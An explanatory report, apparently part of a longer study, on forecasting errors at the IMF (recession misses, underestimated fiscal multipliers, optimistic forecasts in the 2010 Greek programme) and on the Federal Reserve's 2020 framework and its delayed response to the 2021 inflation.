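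The results were less reassuring for forecasts three to five years ahead. Between two-thirds and three-quarters of 180 countries grew more slowly on average than the IMF had predicted, although the gap was statistically significant in only 20 to 30 percent of them. These forecasts were also somewhat less accurate than private ones. Many staff members gave the evaluators the impression that they took less care over these longer-term forecasts, even though the IMF's assessments of government debt depend on them.

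The evaluators found that learning from past errors was the weakest part of the process. Only half of the desk economists who responded said anyone had analysed forecast errors for their country while they were in the job. The evaluators wanted a more systematic review of errors, better handovers between desk economists, and public access to all past forecasts alongside the outcomes.

### How often the IMF sees a recession coming

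An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, counted the misses. They took 63 countries between 1992 and 2014 and defined a recession as a calendar year in which output fell. This gave them 153 recessions and 1,153 other years. The IMF's record was as follows:

| Date of forecast | Recessions forecast | Recessions missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 6 | 147 | 14 |
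| October of the year before | 17 | 136 | 11 |
| April of the recession year | 81 | 72 | 24 |
| October of the recession year | 113 | 40 | 27 |

Private forecasters did no better. The average private forecast in April of the year before correctly predicted a fall in output in only 5 of the 153 cases.

An analyst named Brigden found that since 1988 the IMF had never forecast a recession in a developed economy more than a few months ahead (BNN Bloomberg, 2019). In his count, even by the spring of the year in which a downturn occurred, the IMF was predicting it less than a quarter of the time, whereas An and colleagues' figures put the share above half. Brigden counted several times as many downturns, including some in very small economies such as Nauru, where data are probably poorer.

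IMF staff did notice that something was wrong, and by October of the year before they had lowered their forecast in 125 of the 153 cases. But they still expected growth in 136. They predicted only 28 recessions at that point, and 17 of them happened. This pattern fits forecasters who predict a recession only when they think it more likely than not. Such forecasters can see a 30 percent chance of a recession and still forecast growth. Most governments would want to know about that risk, and they could learn of it from a forecast that gave the probability of a recession.

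Staff also have reasons to avoid standing out. Several told the evaluators that a desk economist who departed from the private consensus had to justify it at length to reviewers, and might prefer not to "rock the boat". Wrongly forecasting a recession may also look worse than missing a boom. But An and colleagues found that forecasters underestimated booms in much the same way as recessions, which they took as evidence that forecasters lack information more than incentives. This finding counts against the idea that forecasters are simply afraid to give bad news, but it is weaker evidence against conformity, because forecasters who stay close to the consensus and to their own previous forecasts would be slow to predict both booms and slumps.

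### What the IMF assumed about budget cuts

In early 2010 many European governments announced plans to reduce their deficits. How much this would hurt growth depended on the fiscal multiplier. If a government cuts spending or raises taxes by 1 percent of national output and output falls by half a percent as a result, the multiplier is 0.5.

Blanchard and Leigh (2013), in *Growth Forecast Errors and Fiscal Multipliers*, tested whether the IMF had assumed too small a multiplier. Blanchard was then the IMF's chief economist. They took the forecasts for 26 European economies in the April 2010 *World Economic Outlook*, compared them with growth over 2010 and 2011, and fitted a line through the errors:

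growth error = α + β × planned tightening + a random remainder

Planned tightening is the forecast improvement in the government's budget balance, as a percentage of output, after removing the effects of booms and slumps. Forecasters knew these plans when they made their forecasts, so this is an efficiency test. If they had judged the effects of tightening correctly on average, β would be zero.

Suppose the forecasters assumed a multiplier of m_f when the true one was m. For a planned tightening of F, they subtracted m_f × F from growth when they should have subtracted m × F. Their error was therefore −(m − m_f) × F, plus the effect of anything else they didn't foresee. So β equals −(m − m_f), which is the amount by which the assumed multiplier was too small, with the sign reversed.

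Blanchard and Leigh estimated β at −1.095, more than four times its standard error, which means that output was about 1 percent below the forecast for each extra percentage point of planned tightening. Differences in planned tightening explained about half of the variation in forecast errors across countries. Investment and household consumption were also lower than forecast, and unemployment rose more than expected.

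The regression estimates how far IMF forecasters underestimated the multiplier, but not the multiplier itself. The forecasters did not write down a single multiplier, because the effect of a budget cut was implicit in their models and judgements. Blanchard and Leigh thought the multiplier assumed in the forecasts had averaged about 0.5, in line with research on the decades before the crisis. Adding the regression's estimate of 1.1 gives a true multiplier of about 1.6, though they said only that it was substantially above 1.

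They also had an explanation for why budget cuts did more harm than usual. Central banks normally soften the effect of cuts by lowering interest rates, but rates were already close to zero. Many households and firms also could not borrow, so they spent less as soon as their incomes fell. For forecasts made in 1997–2008, β was only −0.08 and not statistically different from zero, which suggests that the IMF's assumption had worked well until conditions changed.

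### Do the results depend on a few countries?

With only 26 economies, one or two extreme cases can change the slope of the line. The *Financial Times* raised this problem after Blanchard and Leigh published an early version in October 2012. When Blanchard and Leigh removed Germany and Greece, which had the largest policy changes, β shrank to −0.78 but remained statistically significant. Without the five countries that had IMF programmes, it was −0.81. Methods that give less weight to unusual cases gave estimates between −0.9 and −1.3.

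When they added ten advanced economies outside Europe, the estimate shrank to −0.54, which chance could explain. Much of the change came from New Zealand, which had suffered an earthquake, and Singapore, which had grown unexpectedly fast. When they gave such cases less weight, the estimate was −0.96. They found no effect for 14 emerging economies outside Europe, perhaps because few of those countries had interest rates near zero.

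Omitted variables are a more serious concern. The governments that planned the largest cuts were often those with high debts or weak banks, and forecasters may have underestimated the damage from those problems rather than from the cuts. Blanchard and Leigh added measures of government debt, default risk, bank stress, household debt and trading partners' budget cuts, mostly one at a time, and β barely changed. They also checked whether governments with ambitious plans had cut more than they had announced, and found no such pattern.

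In 2014 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that publishes its own forecasts, instead attributed the errors mainly to forecasters' assumptions that the euro crisis would fade and that governments' borrowing costs would fall. It also suggested that the multiplier result depended on including Greece. Blanchard and Leigh had argued that weak growth could itself raise borrowing costs, so correcting for those costs could remove part of the effect they wanted to measure. When they made the correction anyway, β was still −0.84.

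They published their data and code so others could repeat the work. CPB, the Netherlands' official forecasting bureau, reproduced the original estimates and then updated them with data from October 2015. It found an even larger effect for 2010–11, −1.31, but estimates close to zero for 2013–14 and 2014–15. Either multipliers had returned to normal or IMF forecasters had learnt from their mistake, but the regression cannot distinguish between these explanations.

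There is therefore strong evidence that the IMF underestimated the harm from budget cuts early in the crisis, even if the exact figure is uncertain. It is harder to say whether the IMF should have known better in 2010. The old assumption fitted the old data, and other official forecasters made similar mistakes. However, a survey of research published in 2009 had mostly reported multipliers above 0.5, and economists had already explained why multipliers would rise when interest rates reached zero. The IMF could at least have published a second forecast with a larger multiplier. Blanchard and Leigh did not conclude that governments should have avoided budget cuts altogether, since high debts also carry risks.

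### Why lending pulls a forecast upwards

In a lending programme, IMF staff and the borrowing government discuss the growth forecast alongside the budget cuts and reforms, and they assume that the government will carry out what it has promised. The IMF also has to judge that the country's public debt is sustainable before it can lend. That judgement depends heavily on growth, because a government's debt is easier to bear when the economy is larger:

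next year's debt ratio = this year's debt ratio × (1 + interest rate) / (1 + growth rate) − primary surplus

A hypothetical country has debt of 150 percent of annual output, pays 5 percent interest on it, and runs a primary surplus (revenue minus all spending other than interest) of 4 percent of output. If its economy grows by 4 percent a year, including inflation, its debt ratio falls to about 123 percent in ten years. If it grows by 2 percent, the ratio rises to about 155 percent. Growth that far ahead is so uncertain that an honest economist could defend either growth rate, but the IMF can approve the loan far more easily if it forecasts 4 percent.

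An optimistic forecast may also persuade other lenders to lend. The programme sets a target for the budget but not for growth, so a government that misses its budget target can blame disappointing growth.

The IMF's evaluation office examined forecasts for 103 programmes from 2002 to 2011. Growth forecasts were unbiased or slightly pessimistic in most programmes, and significantly optimistic only in those with exceptional access, the IMF's term for lending above its normal limits. These exceptional-access programmes made up less than 15 percent of the sample but received more than 80 percent of the money. Their budget balance forecasts were pessimistic, which made the budget targets easier to meet. Both biases make sense if the forecasts were partly negotiated.

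The optimism may also have an innocent explanation, since the largest loans go to countries in the deepest crises, where everyone's forecasts tend to be too high. The evaluators compared the IMF's initial forecasts for nine programmes with private forecasts and found them about equally accurate, even though private forecasters had no loan to justify. But the IMF typically reduced or reversed its optimism at the first programme review, about three months after the start, while private forecasts changed more slowly. Staff may have held back doubts until the Board approved the loan, or they may just have had better access to new data from the government. The statistics are not enough to tell which explanation is right, but the papers from a single programme can provide further clues.

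### Greece, 2010

In October 2009 a new Greek government announced that its predecessor had greatly understated the budget deficit. Investors became unwilling to lend, and in May 2010 Greece agreed a rescue of €110 billion with the IMF, the European Commission and the European Central Bank. The IMF's share was €30 billion, its largest loan ever relative to a member's quota, the financial contribution that normally determines how much a country can borrow.

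The IMF's staff evaluated the programme in the IMF's *Greece* (2013). The report compares the original projections with what happened:

| | Projected in May 2010 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Change in output, 2009 to 2012 | −5.5% | −17% |
| Unemployment rate, 2012 | 15% | 25% |

IMF staff had assumed a multiplier of 0.5 for Greece, and later doubled it. The programme planned to tighten the budget by about 10 percent of output by 2011, so doubling the multiplier adds about 5 points to the expected fall in output, a little under half of the 11.5-point miss. Using Blanchard and Leigh's estimate adds about 11 points, enough to explain nearly all of it. That seems like too much, because Greece was one of the countries from which they calculated the estimate and other things clearly went wrong.

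The programme relied on reforms to make Greek firms more competitive, because a country that uses the euro cannot devalue its currency. Staff estimated that Greece needed to improve its competitiveness by 20 to 30 percent. They projected a gain of only about 3 percent by 2013, yet still expected growth to return in 2012. Many of the reforms stalled, and political turmoil and talk of Greece leaving the euro further damaged confidence. Staff usually correct programme forecasts early, but they largely kept their original growth projections for Greece until December 2011, nineteen months into the programme.

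The IMF's growth projections for Greece for 2010 and 2011 were gloomier than the private consensus, so it would be too simple to say that it invented a rosy forecast to justify the loan. For 2011, the IMF expected output to fall by 2.6 percent, while private forecasters expected a fall of 1.6 percent. On debt, however, many outside economists were more pessimistic than the IMF. In the spring of 2010 they predicted that Greece would have to default or restructure its debt, so that its creditors would get back less than they were owed.

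IMF staff also had doubts. The rules for exceptional access required a high probability that the country's debt was sustainable, and staff could not vouch for that even if Greece did everything it had promised. They still favoured the loan because a Greek default could have set off a wider crisis in the euro area. At the meeting where it approved the loan, the Board therefore added an exemption for cases with a high risk of spreading to other countries. *Living with Rules* (Schadler 2016), a background paper for a later evaluation, examines how the IMF applied these rules to Greece.

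Staff also warned the Board that a combination of fairly mild shocks would push debt above 220 percent of output by 2020, with the ratio still rising. But the central forecast, which must show sustainable debt in every IMF programme, had debt falling to 120 percent by the same date. The programme included no plan for the higher-debt scenario.

The most suspicious figure in the record is the forecast of Greece's privatisation receipts, which was highest when the programme most needed them. At the outset, IMF staff expected Greece to raise about €10 billion by selling state property. In July 2011, with the debt outlook worsening, they raised this to €50 billion, even though Greece had made little progress with sales. By December, private creditors were expected to accept losses, so the IMF no longer needed such large receipts to make the debt look sustainable, and staff cut the figure sharply.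 There were some other reasons for these changes. The Greek parliament approved a privatisation strategy in mid-2011, and share prices fell later in the year.

The 2013 report is unusually frank for a self-assessment. Its staff team called the growth projections too optimistic and wrote that restructuring the debt at the start would have been better for Greece, although its euro partners would not accept it. Delaying the restructuring until March 2012 let many private creditors get their money out and left more of the losses to taxpayers. The team still judged the loan necessary and defended the pace of the budget cuts, because slower cuts would have required more money than anyone was willing to lend. This defence is only partly persuasive, because a realistic forecast would have shown in 2010 that €110 billion was too little without a restructuring, and Greece's partners would have had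 to choose openly between lending more and restructuring the debt.

The IMF lent to Greece again in 2012, and its staff evaluated this second programme in *Greece* (2017). They credited the country with significant progress in reducing its imbalances but acknowledged that this had brought great hardship for society.

### The evaluation that could not find the papers

In 2016 the IMF's evaluation office published its own evaluation of the Greek, Irish and Portuguese programmes. *The IMF's Role in Greece* (Wyplosz and Sgherri, 2016), one of the background papers, covers how the IMF worked with its European partners under exceptional constraints.

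The evaluators had trouble obtaining documents. IMF staff had prepared some papers on sensitive matters outside the usual channels, and the evaluators could not find written records on other such matters. In some cases they could not determine who had made a decision or what information that person had.

These gaps matter most for judging motive. Anyone can compare the 2010 growth forecast with the outcome, but finding out whether managers asked for a more hopeful figure requires drafts, messages and notes of meetings. A reviewer who applies Svensson's *ex ante* test also has to know what the decision-makers knew. The evaluation office had a formal right to almost all IMF documents, but that right helped little when nobody had filed them. In January 2016, a few months before the evaluation appeared, the Board removed the exemption it had created for Greece.

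### What later evaluations found

The IMF's evaluation office examined 38 exceptional access programmes, including Greece's, in an evaluation that the Board discussed in December 2024. The evaluation covered the period from 2002, when the IMF adopted its rules for such lending, to mid-2023. The evaluators judged only about a third of the programmes successful, a record similar to that of the IMF's ordinary programmes. Governments had mostly done what they agreed to do, so the evaluators suspected flaws in the programmes' design, including overoptimistic forecasts and exaggerated hopes that private investors would return.

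The evaluators looked for "reverse engineering", in which staff started with the loan and worked backwards to a favourable assessment. They found no direct evidence of it, but many people continued to suspect it. This finding is only mildly reassuring, because staff could choose the more convenient of two defensible forecasts without leaving any trace. The evaluators also found that once a programme was under way, staff rarely changed their assessment of whether the country met the criteria.

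The IMF had not comprehensively reviewed the rules since 2004, and had adjusted them in response to particular countries. The evaluators recommended regular reviews and better use of the evaluations that staff write after each large loan. They also wanted staff to explain to the Board why they expected a programme to work and what could go wrong. The Board broadly supported all five recommendations.

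Overoptimistic forecasts may do harm beyond leading the IMF to approve a bad loan. In *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism*, Beaudry and Willems (2018) found that recessions, budget problems and difficulties in paying foreign bills were more likely in countries where past growth expectations had been too high. Bad luck could explain this pattern, because a country hit by it would show both an overoptimistic forecast and a later crisis. To separate the effect of optimism from bad luck, they used the IMF's practice of moving mission chiefs between countries. Some chiefs are habitually more optimistic than others, so a country may get a higher forecast because of who is in charge. The harm seemed to come through borrowing, as governments and firms took on debts that only faster growth would have made affordable.

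The most recent evaluation, from December 2025, covers the IMF's advice on taxes, spending and debt since 2008. According to the Bretton Woods Project's *IEO's fiscal policy evaluation highlights serious flaws in IMF surveillance*, the evaluators found that the IMF generally weighed controlling debt against supporting output when it advised rich countries, but often put deficit reduction first in poorer ones. They also found that staff had not considered how budget cuts that fall heavily on poor households could provoke a political backlash. The Bretton Woods Project campaigns on inequality and so emphasises such findings, but this one also matters for forecasting, because a forecast that assumes a government will carry out every cut also assumes that voters will tolerate them. In Greece, the 2013 team found that the burden had fallen unevenly and that some of the political turmoil had stemmed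 from weak support for the programme.

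## The Federal Reserve's 2019–2020 framework review and the inflation that followed

The IMF reviews described so far mostly looked back at a failure, but the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, reviewed its policy framework in 2019, when unemployment was near a 50-year low and inflation was only slightly below the Fed's 2 percent goal. The Fed adopted a new framework in August 2020. By March 2021 inflation had passed 2 percent, on its way to its highest level in four decades, and the Fed waited another year to raise its interest rate. Economists still disagree about how much of that delay the new framework caused.

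Congress has told the Fed to pursue maximum employment and stable prices. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which brings together the Fed's governors and the presidents of its regional banks, sets the interest rate. When firms cannot find workers, they bid up wages and then raise prices, so economists usually take maximum employment to mean the highest level that does not push up inflation. Nobody can observe that level, so the FOMC has to estimate it.

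In 2012 the FOMC put its strategy in writing for the first time. It set the 2 percent goal, promised to reduce "deviations" of employment from its maximum in either direction, and said it would take a "balanced approach" when its two goals conflicted. The committee reaffirmed this statement every January with few changes. Members regarded it as "quasi-constitutional", according to *The Origins, Structure, and Results of the Federal Reserve's 2019–20 Review* (Gourio, Johannsen and López-Salido, 2025), a history by Fed staff.

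### Why low inflation worried the Fed

Inflation averaged about 1.35 percent a year from 2012 to 2019, and the FOMC was concerned about its room to cut rates in the next recession. It had cut its rate by 5.5 percentage points in the 2001 downturn and by 5 points in the 2008 downturn. At the end of 2018 the rate was only 2.25 to 2.5 percent, as Hrung (2025) notes in *The Federal Reserve's monetary policy framework*. The Fed therefore had less than half as much room to cut before reaching the effective lower bound, the level near zero below which it cannot usefully cut.

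Low inflation can shrink that room further. Borrowers care about the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus the inflation they expect. When the Fed's rate is zero and people expect 2 percent inflation, the real rate is −2 percent. If expected inflation then falls to 1 percent, the real rate rises to −1 percent, and the Fed cannot cut its rate to offset the change. Spending weakens, which lowers inflation further.

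The FOMC also thought it had learnt from a bad forecast. In December 2015 it raised interest rates because unemployment had fallen to 5.0 percent, close to the 4.9 percent that members considered the lowest sustainable rate. They expected inflation to rise to their 2 percent goal. Unemployment then fell to 3.7 percent by July 2019, but inflation stayed below the goal. One widely cited estimate suggested that a one-point fall in unemployment added only about a third of a point to inflation. Economists call this relationship the Phillips curve, and they describe it as flat when the effect is this small. Many policymakers concluded that the Fed had raised rates too early because of a forecast, and had needlessly kept people out of work.

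### How the review worked, and what it left out

Fed chair Jerome Powell commissioned the review, and vice chair Richard Clarida led it. The Fed announced it in November 2018. A paper published that year had proposed that the Fed review its framework regularly, according to Brookings' *How will the Federal Reserve revise its framework in 2025*.

Clarida set out the review's scope in a speech, *The Federal Reserve's Review of Its Monetary Policy Strategy, Tools, and Communication* (2019). The Fed would take as given the goals set by Congress and the 2 percent inflation goal, which the FOMC had chosen. It would consider whether to make up for past misses of the inflation goal, whether it needed new tools and how it could communicate better.

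The review excluded the 2 percent inflation goal, so part of its answer was settled before it began. With a goal of 3 or 4 percent, interest rates would normally be higher and the Fed would have more room to cut them. Without that option, the main alternatives were stronger tools for use when rates are at their lower bound and strategies that raised inflation temporarily. There were sensible reasons for the exclusion, since a central bank that reopens its goal may lead people to doubt that it will stick to any goal.

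The Fed then gathered evidence in three ways. One was a series of fifteen public events, called Fed Listens, where policymakers met workers, employers and community groups. Participants mainly said that a strong labour market was at last helping people who had struggled to find work, including some with criminal records. Hardly anyone mentioned inflation, and many could not see why the Fed wanted more of it. In December 2019 FOMC members remarked that the public might feel differently if inflation ran well above 2 percent.

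In June 2019 the Fed held a research conference in Chicago, with papers by outside academics on its past policy, its tools and alternative strategies. Federal Reserve System staff also prepared eleven papers, which the FOMC discussed over five meetings between July 2019 and January 2020. The most influential set compared "makeup" strategies, in which a central bank follows a period of low inflation with one of higher inflation. Simulations suggested that these strategies would bring moderate benefits if people believed the central bank would follow through.

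Both Clarida and the staff pointed out that the promise behind a makeup strategy is hard to believe. The strategy helps during a slump because people expect low rates and higher inflation afterwards. Once the slump is over, the central bank has already had the benefit and would rather avoid the inflation, which is why economists call the promise time-inconsistent. To make it credible, the central bank has to commit itself in advance, which leaves it less able to respond if circumstances change.

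### What the FOMC changed in August 2020

The pandemic delayed the end of the review, and the FOMC published its new statement on 27 August 2020. The committee now sought inflation that "averages 2 percent over time", and said that after inflation had been below 2 percent for a long period, it would probably aim for a rate moderately above 2 percent for a while. Powell called this a flexible form of average inflation targeting.

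Suppose prices start at 100 and the inflation goal is 2 percent a year. After five years they should be at 110.4. If inflation is 1.5 percent instead, they reach only 107.7, about 2.4 percent below the intended path. Under the 2012 strategy, the Fed would have ignored the gap and aimed for 2 percent from then on. Closing the gap would take five more years with inflation at 2.5 percent, or about two and a half years at 3 percent.

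That calculation starts from the day the shortfall began. A central bank could instead average inflation over a fixed number of years. If inflation has been 1.5 percent for a long time and then rises to 2.5 percent, a two-year average reaches 2 percent after one year, a four-year average after two years, and a ten-year average after five. The FOMC did not choose a window, and Gourio and colleagues confirm that it deliberately adopted no formula.

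The choice of starting point mattered as soon as inflation rose. The next table gives average inflation up to May 2021 from three possible starting points. The last two figures come from Romer and Romer's *Did the Federal Reserve's 2020 Policy Framework Limit Its Response to Inflation?* (2024), and the first is a rough calculation from annual averages.

| Counting from | Average inflation to May 2021 | Past shortfall made up? |
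|---|---|---|
| Start of 2012, when the FOMC adopted its 2 percent goal | about 1.5% | No |
| February 2020, just before the pandemic | 2.6% | Yes |
| August 2020, when it adopted the new framework | 3.8% | Yes |

Measured from 2012, prices in May 2021 were more than 4 percent below the intended path, a gap that could have justified several more years of 3 percent inflation. Clarida preferred to count from August 2020 and said that the average should affect only the date of the first rate rise, but the FOMC never put that interpretation in its statement. English, a former Fed economist, and Sack later argued that the goal was too vague to shape public expectations, as Brookings' *The Fed does listen* reports. The averaging also worked in only one direction, because the FOMC did not promise to follow high inflation with low inflation.

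The other main change concerned employment. The FOMC replaced "deviations" from maximum employment with "shortfalls", so low unemployment would no longer be a reason to raise interest rates without signs of unwanted inflation or some other danger. It called maximum employment a "broad-based and inclusive" goal and stopped citing an estimate of the sustainable unemployment rate. It also removed the words "balanced approach", although staff deny that this ranked one goal above the other.

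Eggertsson and Kohn (2023), in *The Inflation Surge of the 2020s*, showed why the word "shortfalls" tends to raise inflation. Kohn is a former vice chair of the Fed. They describe a central bank that tries to minimise a loss of this kind:

loss = (inflation − 2)² + λ × (employment gap)²

The employment gap is the difference between employment and its maximum level, and λ is the weight the Fed gives that gap. Under the 2012 strategy, λ was the same whether employment was above or below its maximum level. Read literally, the 2020 statement sets λ to zero when employment is above that level.

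Suppose unemployment is equally likely to end up one point above or below the rate the bank aims for. If the bank aims for the sustainable rate, it has a one-point shortfall half the time. If it aims half a point lower, the shortfall is only half a point, and the bank ignores the one-and-a-half-point overshoot that is equally likely. The bank will therefore keep unemployment somewhat below the sustainable rate on average. With a flat Phillips curve, this adds less than 0.2 points to inflation, which may be an acceptable trade-off. It adds much more if inflation responds more strongly once workers become scarce. The FOMC knowingly accepted this bias to offset the opposite bias caused by the lower bound on interest rates.

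### From the September 2020 promise to the first rate rise

Three weeks after publishing the framework, the FOMC applied it by issuing forward guidance, a public statement about future interest rates that is meant to influence what people expect. The FOMC said it expected to keep its rate near zero until employment had reached its maximum, inflation had risen to 2 percent, and inflation was on track to exceed 2 percent moderately for some time.

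The guidance looked safe because members projected that inflation would not reach 2 percent until 2024. It suited a slow recovery like the one after 2008, when employment recovered long before inflation did. Two members dissented. Neel Kashkari of the Minneapolis Fed wanted to keep rates at zero until core inflation, which excludes food and energy, had reached 2 percent on a sustained basis. Robert Kaplan of the Dallas Fed wanted more freedom to change course later.

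In December 2020 the FOMC also promised to keep buying at least $120 billion of bonds a month until it had made substantial further progress towards its goals. Such purchases hold down long-term interest rates. It later indicated that it would give plenty of notice before slowing the purchases, and would finish them before raising its rate. The table shows the guidance through to its end, with the latest 12-month inflation figure available at each meeting.

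| Meeting | Inflation | What the FOMC did |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Below 2% | Set three conditions for a rate rise |
| December 2020 | Below 2% | Tied its bond purchases to progress on its goals |
| June 2021 | 3.6% | Kept its rate near zero, with many members judging employment far from its maximum |
| September 2021 | 4.2% | Kept its rate near zero, with even the keenest members discussing a rise only by late 2022 |
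| December 2021 | 5.0% | Agreed that inflation had met its conditions, but kept waiting for employment |
| March 2022 | Above 5% (core) | Raised its rate for the first time |

Inflation went on to peak at 6.8 percent in June 2022, on the first published figures.

The FOMC had said it would adjust policy if risks emerged that could impede its goals, but it never used this clause. In April 2021 some members saw it as an advantage of the guidance that they would respond to observed progress rather than uncertain forecasts. A couple of others warned that inflation might build up before it was visible enough to prompt a response. Powell said in November 2022 that he probably wouldn't again require both goals to be met before raising rates.

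### Did the framework delay the response?

Eggertsson and Kohn think the framework's shortfalls language and inflation averaging made the FOMC more tolerant of inflation. In their view, the FOMC's forward guidance made matters worse by going beyond what the framework required. Under that guidance, inflation could in principle have risen to any level without triggering a rate rise, as long as the FOMC judged employment too low.

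They also think the FOMC misjudged employment. It looked mainly at measures such as the unemployment rate, which was still 6.1 percent in March 2021. The ratio of job vacancies to unemployed people, which had averaged 0.63 from 1993 to 2008, was already 0.88 that month. It passed 1 in May and reached about 2 by the time the Fed raised rates. Kaplan and his staff at the Dallas Fed drew attention to this ratio in May 2021, with little effect.

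Romer and Romer agree that the framework caused delay, but they blame the FOMC's ambitious idea of maximum employment, which it treated as a separate condition, and its decision to stop acting in advance. They read the FOMC's statements and minutes, and its leaders' speeches, from August 2020 to the end of 2022, and asked whether each change had ever given the FOMC a reason to wait. They found that the averaging had not given it one, because inflation had more than satisfied both inflation conditions by mid-2021. The shortfalls language had not given it one either, because that language matters only when employment is above its maximum, and the FOMC did not think employment had even reached its maximum until March 2022.

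The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Romer and Romer tested whether the shortfalls rule applied, while Eggertsson and Kohn also suggest that it may have changed how members read the data. A committee that fears only shortfalls will tend to trust the indicators that show one. Minutes are poor evidence of this because members are unlikely to notice themselves doing it. Full transcripts may help, but the Fed releases them only after five years. Those for 2020 appeared in January 2026, and according to Axios' *New 2020 transcripts show Fed's pandemic response* (2026), they show officials reaching a broad consensus that year to focus on the job market.

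Romer and Romer's claim about an over-ambitious employment goal needs some qualification. At the September 2021 meeting, unemployment was 5.2 percent and FOMC members thought about 4 percent was sustainable, so even a committee with a modest, traditional idea of maximum employment would have seen a shortfall. The larger change was that the FOMC had to eliminate the shortfall before it could respond to inflation. Under the 2012 "balanced approach," it would have had to weigh unemployment about one percentage point too high against inflation more than two points too high.

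Cardamone, Consolvo and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion about averaging in a statistical study. They estimated how the Fed's interest rate responded to inflation before and after 2020, and found that after 2020 it followed average inflation rather than current inflation. That fits the announced strategy, but an average rises more slowly than current inflation, so a central bank that responds late for any reason will look as if it is following an average. Romer and Romer's documents are better evidence of why the FOMC waited.

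Fed officials and staff have defended the framework. In *A Roadmap for the Federal Reserve's 2025 Review of Its Monetary Policy*, Leduc, Paulson and colleagues (2025) wrote that the framework had not prevented the FOMC from responding forcefully, as its later rate rises proved, and that inflation had surged in most countries, whatever framework the central bank used. Powell has called the idea of a moderate, intentional overshoot irrelevant, because the inflation that arrived was neither moderate nor intentional. Evans (2024), who was president of the Chicago Fed when the FOMC adopted the framework, argued in *Considerations for a Post-Pandemic Monetary Policy Framework* that it remained broad and flexible enough for future challenges. *In defense of the 2020 Fed framework's emphasis on full employment*, from the advocacy group Employ America, disputes Romer and Romer's criticism of the employment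 language.

The international comparison is good evidence that the framework was not the main cause of the inflation, but much weaker evidence about whether the Fed could have acted sooner. The argument that the framework allowed a forceful response is correct about the August 2020 statement, but it leaves out the September guidance, which the FOMC itself presented as the way to carry out the framework.

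Officials' better defence is that almost everyone expected the inflation to fade. At the end of 2021, the typical forecaster, inside and outside the Fed, still expected it to drop to about 2.5 percent in 2022. A central bank with the old framework and the same forecasts might also have waited to raise interest rates.

Svensson's *ex ante* test judges a decision by the forecasts available when it was made. In September 2021, FOMC members expected inflation to fall almost to 2 percent but stay slightly above it. They expected unemployment to be 3.8 percent at the end of 2022 and 3.5 percent a year later, below the rate they considered sustainable. So even on these forecasts, which proved far too optimistic, they expected to meet or overshoot both goals while their policy rate was near zero, about 2.5 percentage points below what they considered normal. The forecasts could have justified starting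 to raise the rate some months earlier, but not the very rapid increases that inflation eventually required.

### How much inflation the delay could explain

Judging how much harm the delay did also requires knowing what caused the inflation. Bernanke and Blanchard (2023) estimated how wages, prices and inflation expectations affect one another in the United States, then used the results to calculate how much each cause contributed to the surge. They attributed most of the early inflation to rising commodity prices and to sudden price increases in particular sectors, where consumers wanted more than firms could supply. The tight labour market had contributed less up to that point, but its effects last longer, so they expected it to matter more as the other shocks faded.

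Benigno and Eggertsson (2023), in *It's Baaack*, instead attributed most of the surge to a shortage of workers. The disagreement arises partly because Bernanke and Blanchard let the labour market affect prices only through wages, while Benigno and Eggertsson let it affect prices directly. They found that the shortage also made supply shocks more inflationary. A firm that cannot hire may raise its prices or turn away customers before it raises pay, and Bernanke and Blanchard's method would count the result as a shock to prices.

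If Bernanke and Blanchard are right, raising rates earlier would have done little about the first wave of inflation. The timing suggests the same, because rate increases usually take a couple of years to affect inflation. Inflation peaked only twelve months after June 2021, about the earliest date at which critics think the Fed should have moved, so it would probably have risen most of the way to that peak anyway. But low rates still contributed to inflation. Bernanke and Blanchard trace part of the rise in commodity prices to strong demand, which the Fed was encouraging.

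Eggertsson and Kohn similarly think that an earlier start would have lowered inflation only somewhat, and that it would have let the Fed raise rates more gradually, with less strain on the financial system. They also point out that people's long-term inflation expectations barely moved, so the public apparently still trusted the Fed to bring inflation down.

### Did the review test the strategy against high inflation?

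The staff considered that their assumptions might be wrong, and one paper tested makeup strategies with a different Phillips curve and with mistaken estimates of economic slack. But none of the eleven papers was mainly about a large surge in inflation. The review's questions concerned the lower bound on interest rates, and Clarida said in 2019 that central banks were generally believed to have effective tools against persistently high inflation. That belief turned out to be largely right, but it was difficult to decide when to use the tools, and the Fed had just promised to wait before using them.

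Christina Romer later said that the framework "almost didn't recognize" that inflation could become very high. Looking further back might have helped. She and David Romer found six periods since 1967 in which Fed staff had forecast unemployment well below its sustainable rate. Inflation followed four of them, and the dot-com boom and bust accompanied a fifth. Only the period just before the pandemic, which the review was studying, ended without serious trouble. Six periods is a small sample, and for the early ones the Romers had to use estimates of the sustainable rate made with hindsight, but the record still gave reason to doubt that the experience of the 2010s would last.

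Fed staff finished the review's main analysis before the pandemic, which they could not have been expected to foresee, but the Fed adopted the new framework in August 2020, months after the pandemic began. Interest rates were back near zero and inflation was low, which seemed to confirm the concerns behind the review. This made it easy to adopt the planned framework without asking whether the recovery from a pandemic would resemble the one after the 2008 financial crisis.

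Staff could also have tested the September guidance without a correct forecast, by asking members what they would do if inflation reached 4 percent while unemployment was still above 5 percent. Under the guidance, members would have kept rates at zero unless they used the escape clause. If they disliked that outcome, they could have added a limit on inflation.

The FOMC had set a limit on forecast inflation before. In December 2012 it said that it would keep rates near zero while unemployment was above 6.5 percent, as long as it expected inflation one to two years ahead to be no higher than 2.5 percent. The same limit would probably have made little difference in 2021, because the FOMC's inflation forecasts stayed below or close to 2.5 percent for almost the whole year. A limit on actual inflation would have forced a discussion by June 2021, but it might also have led the FOMC to raise rates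 in response to a brief jump in prices, which members were trying to avoid.

The Fed failed to foresee how long the inflation would last, as did nearly all forecasters, and no review could have guaranteed a better forecast. But it also made a commitment that depended on inflation staying low, without working out what the commitment would require if inflation rose. Its earlier forecasting errors had contributed to this second mistake. After overpredicting inflation in 2015, the FOMC decided to rely less on forecasts. Romer and Romer argue that it should instead have used its errors to improve its forecasts.

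No voting member dissented in 2021, after the guidance was in place, and Eggertsson and Kohn suspect that members saw policy as settled until the conditions were met. Eggertsson and Kohn recommended that the Fed test its next framework against a larger and more varied set of scenarios. Staff did some of this testing for the following review and found that a strategy focused on employment shortfalls can produce rapid inflation when supply is constrained. The FOMC removed both the shortfalls language and inflation averaging from its framework in August 2025.

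## The Federal Reserve's 2025 revision and its 2026 task forces

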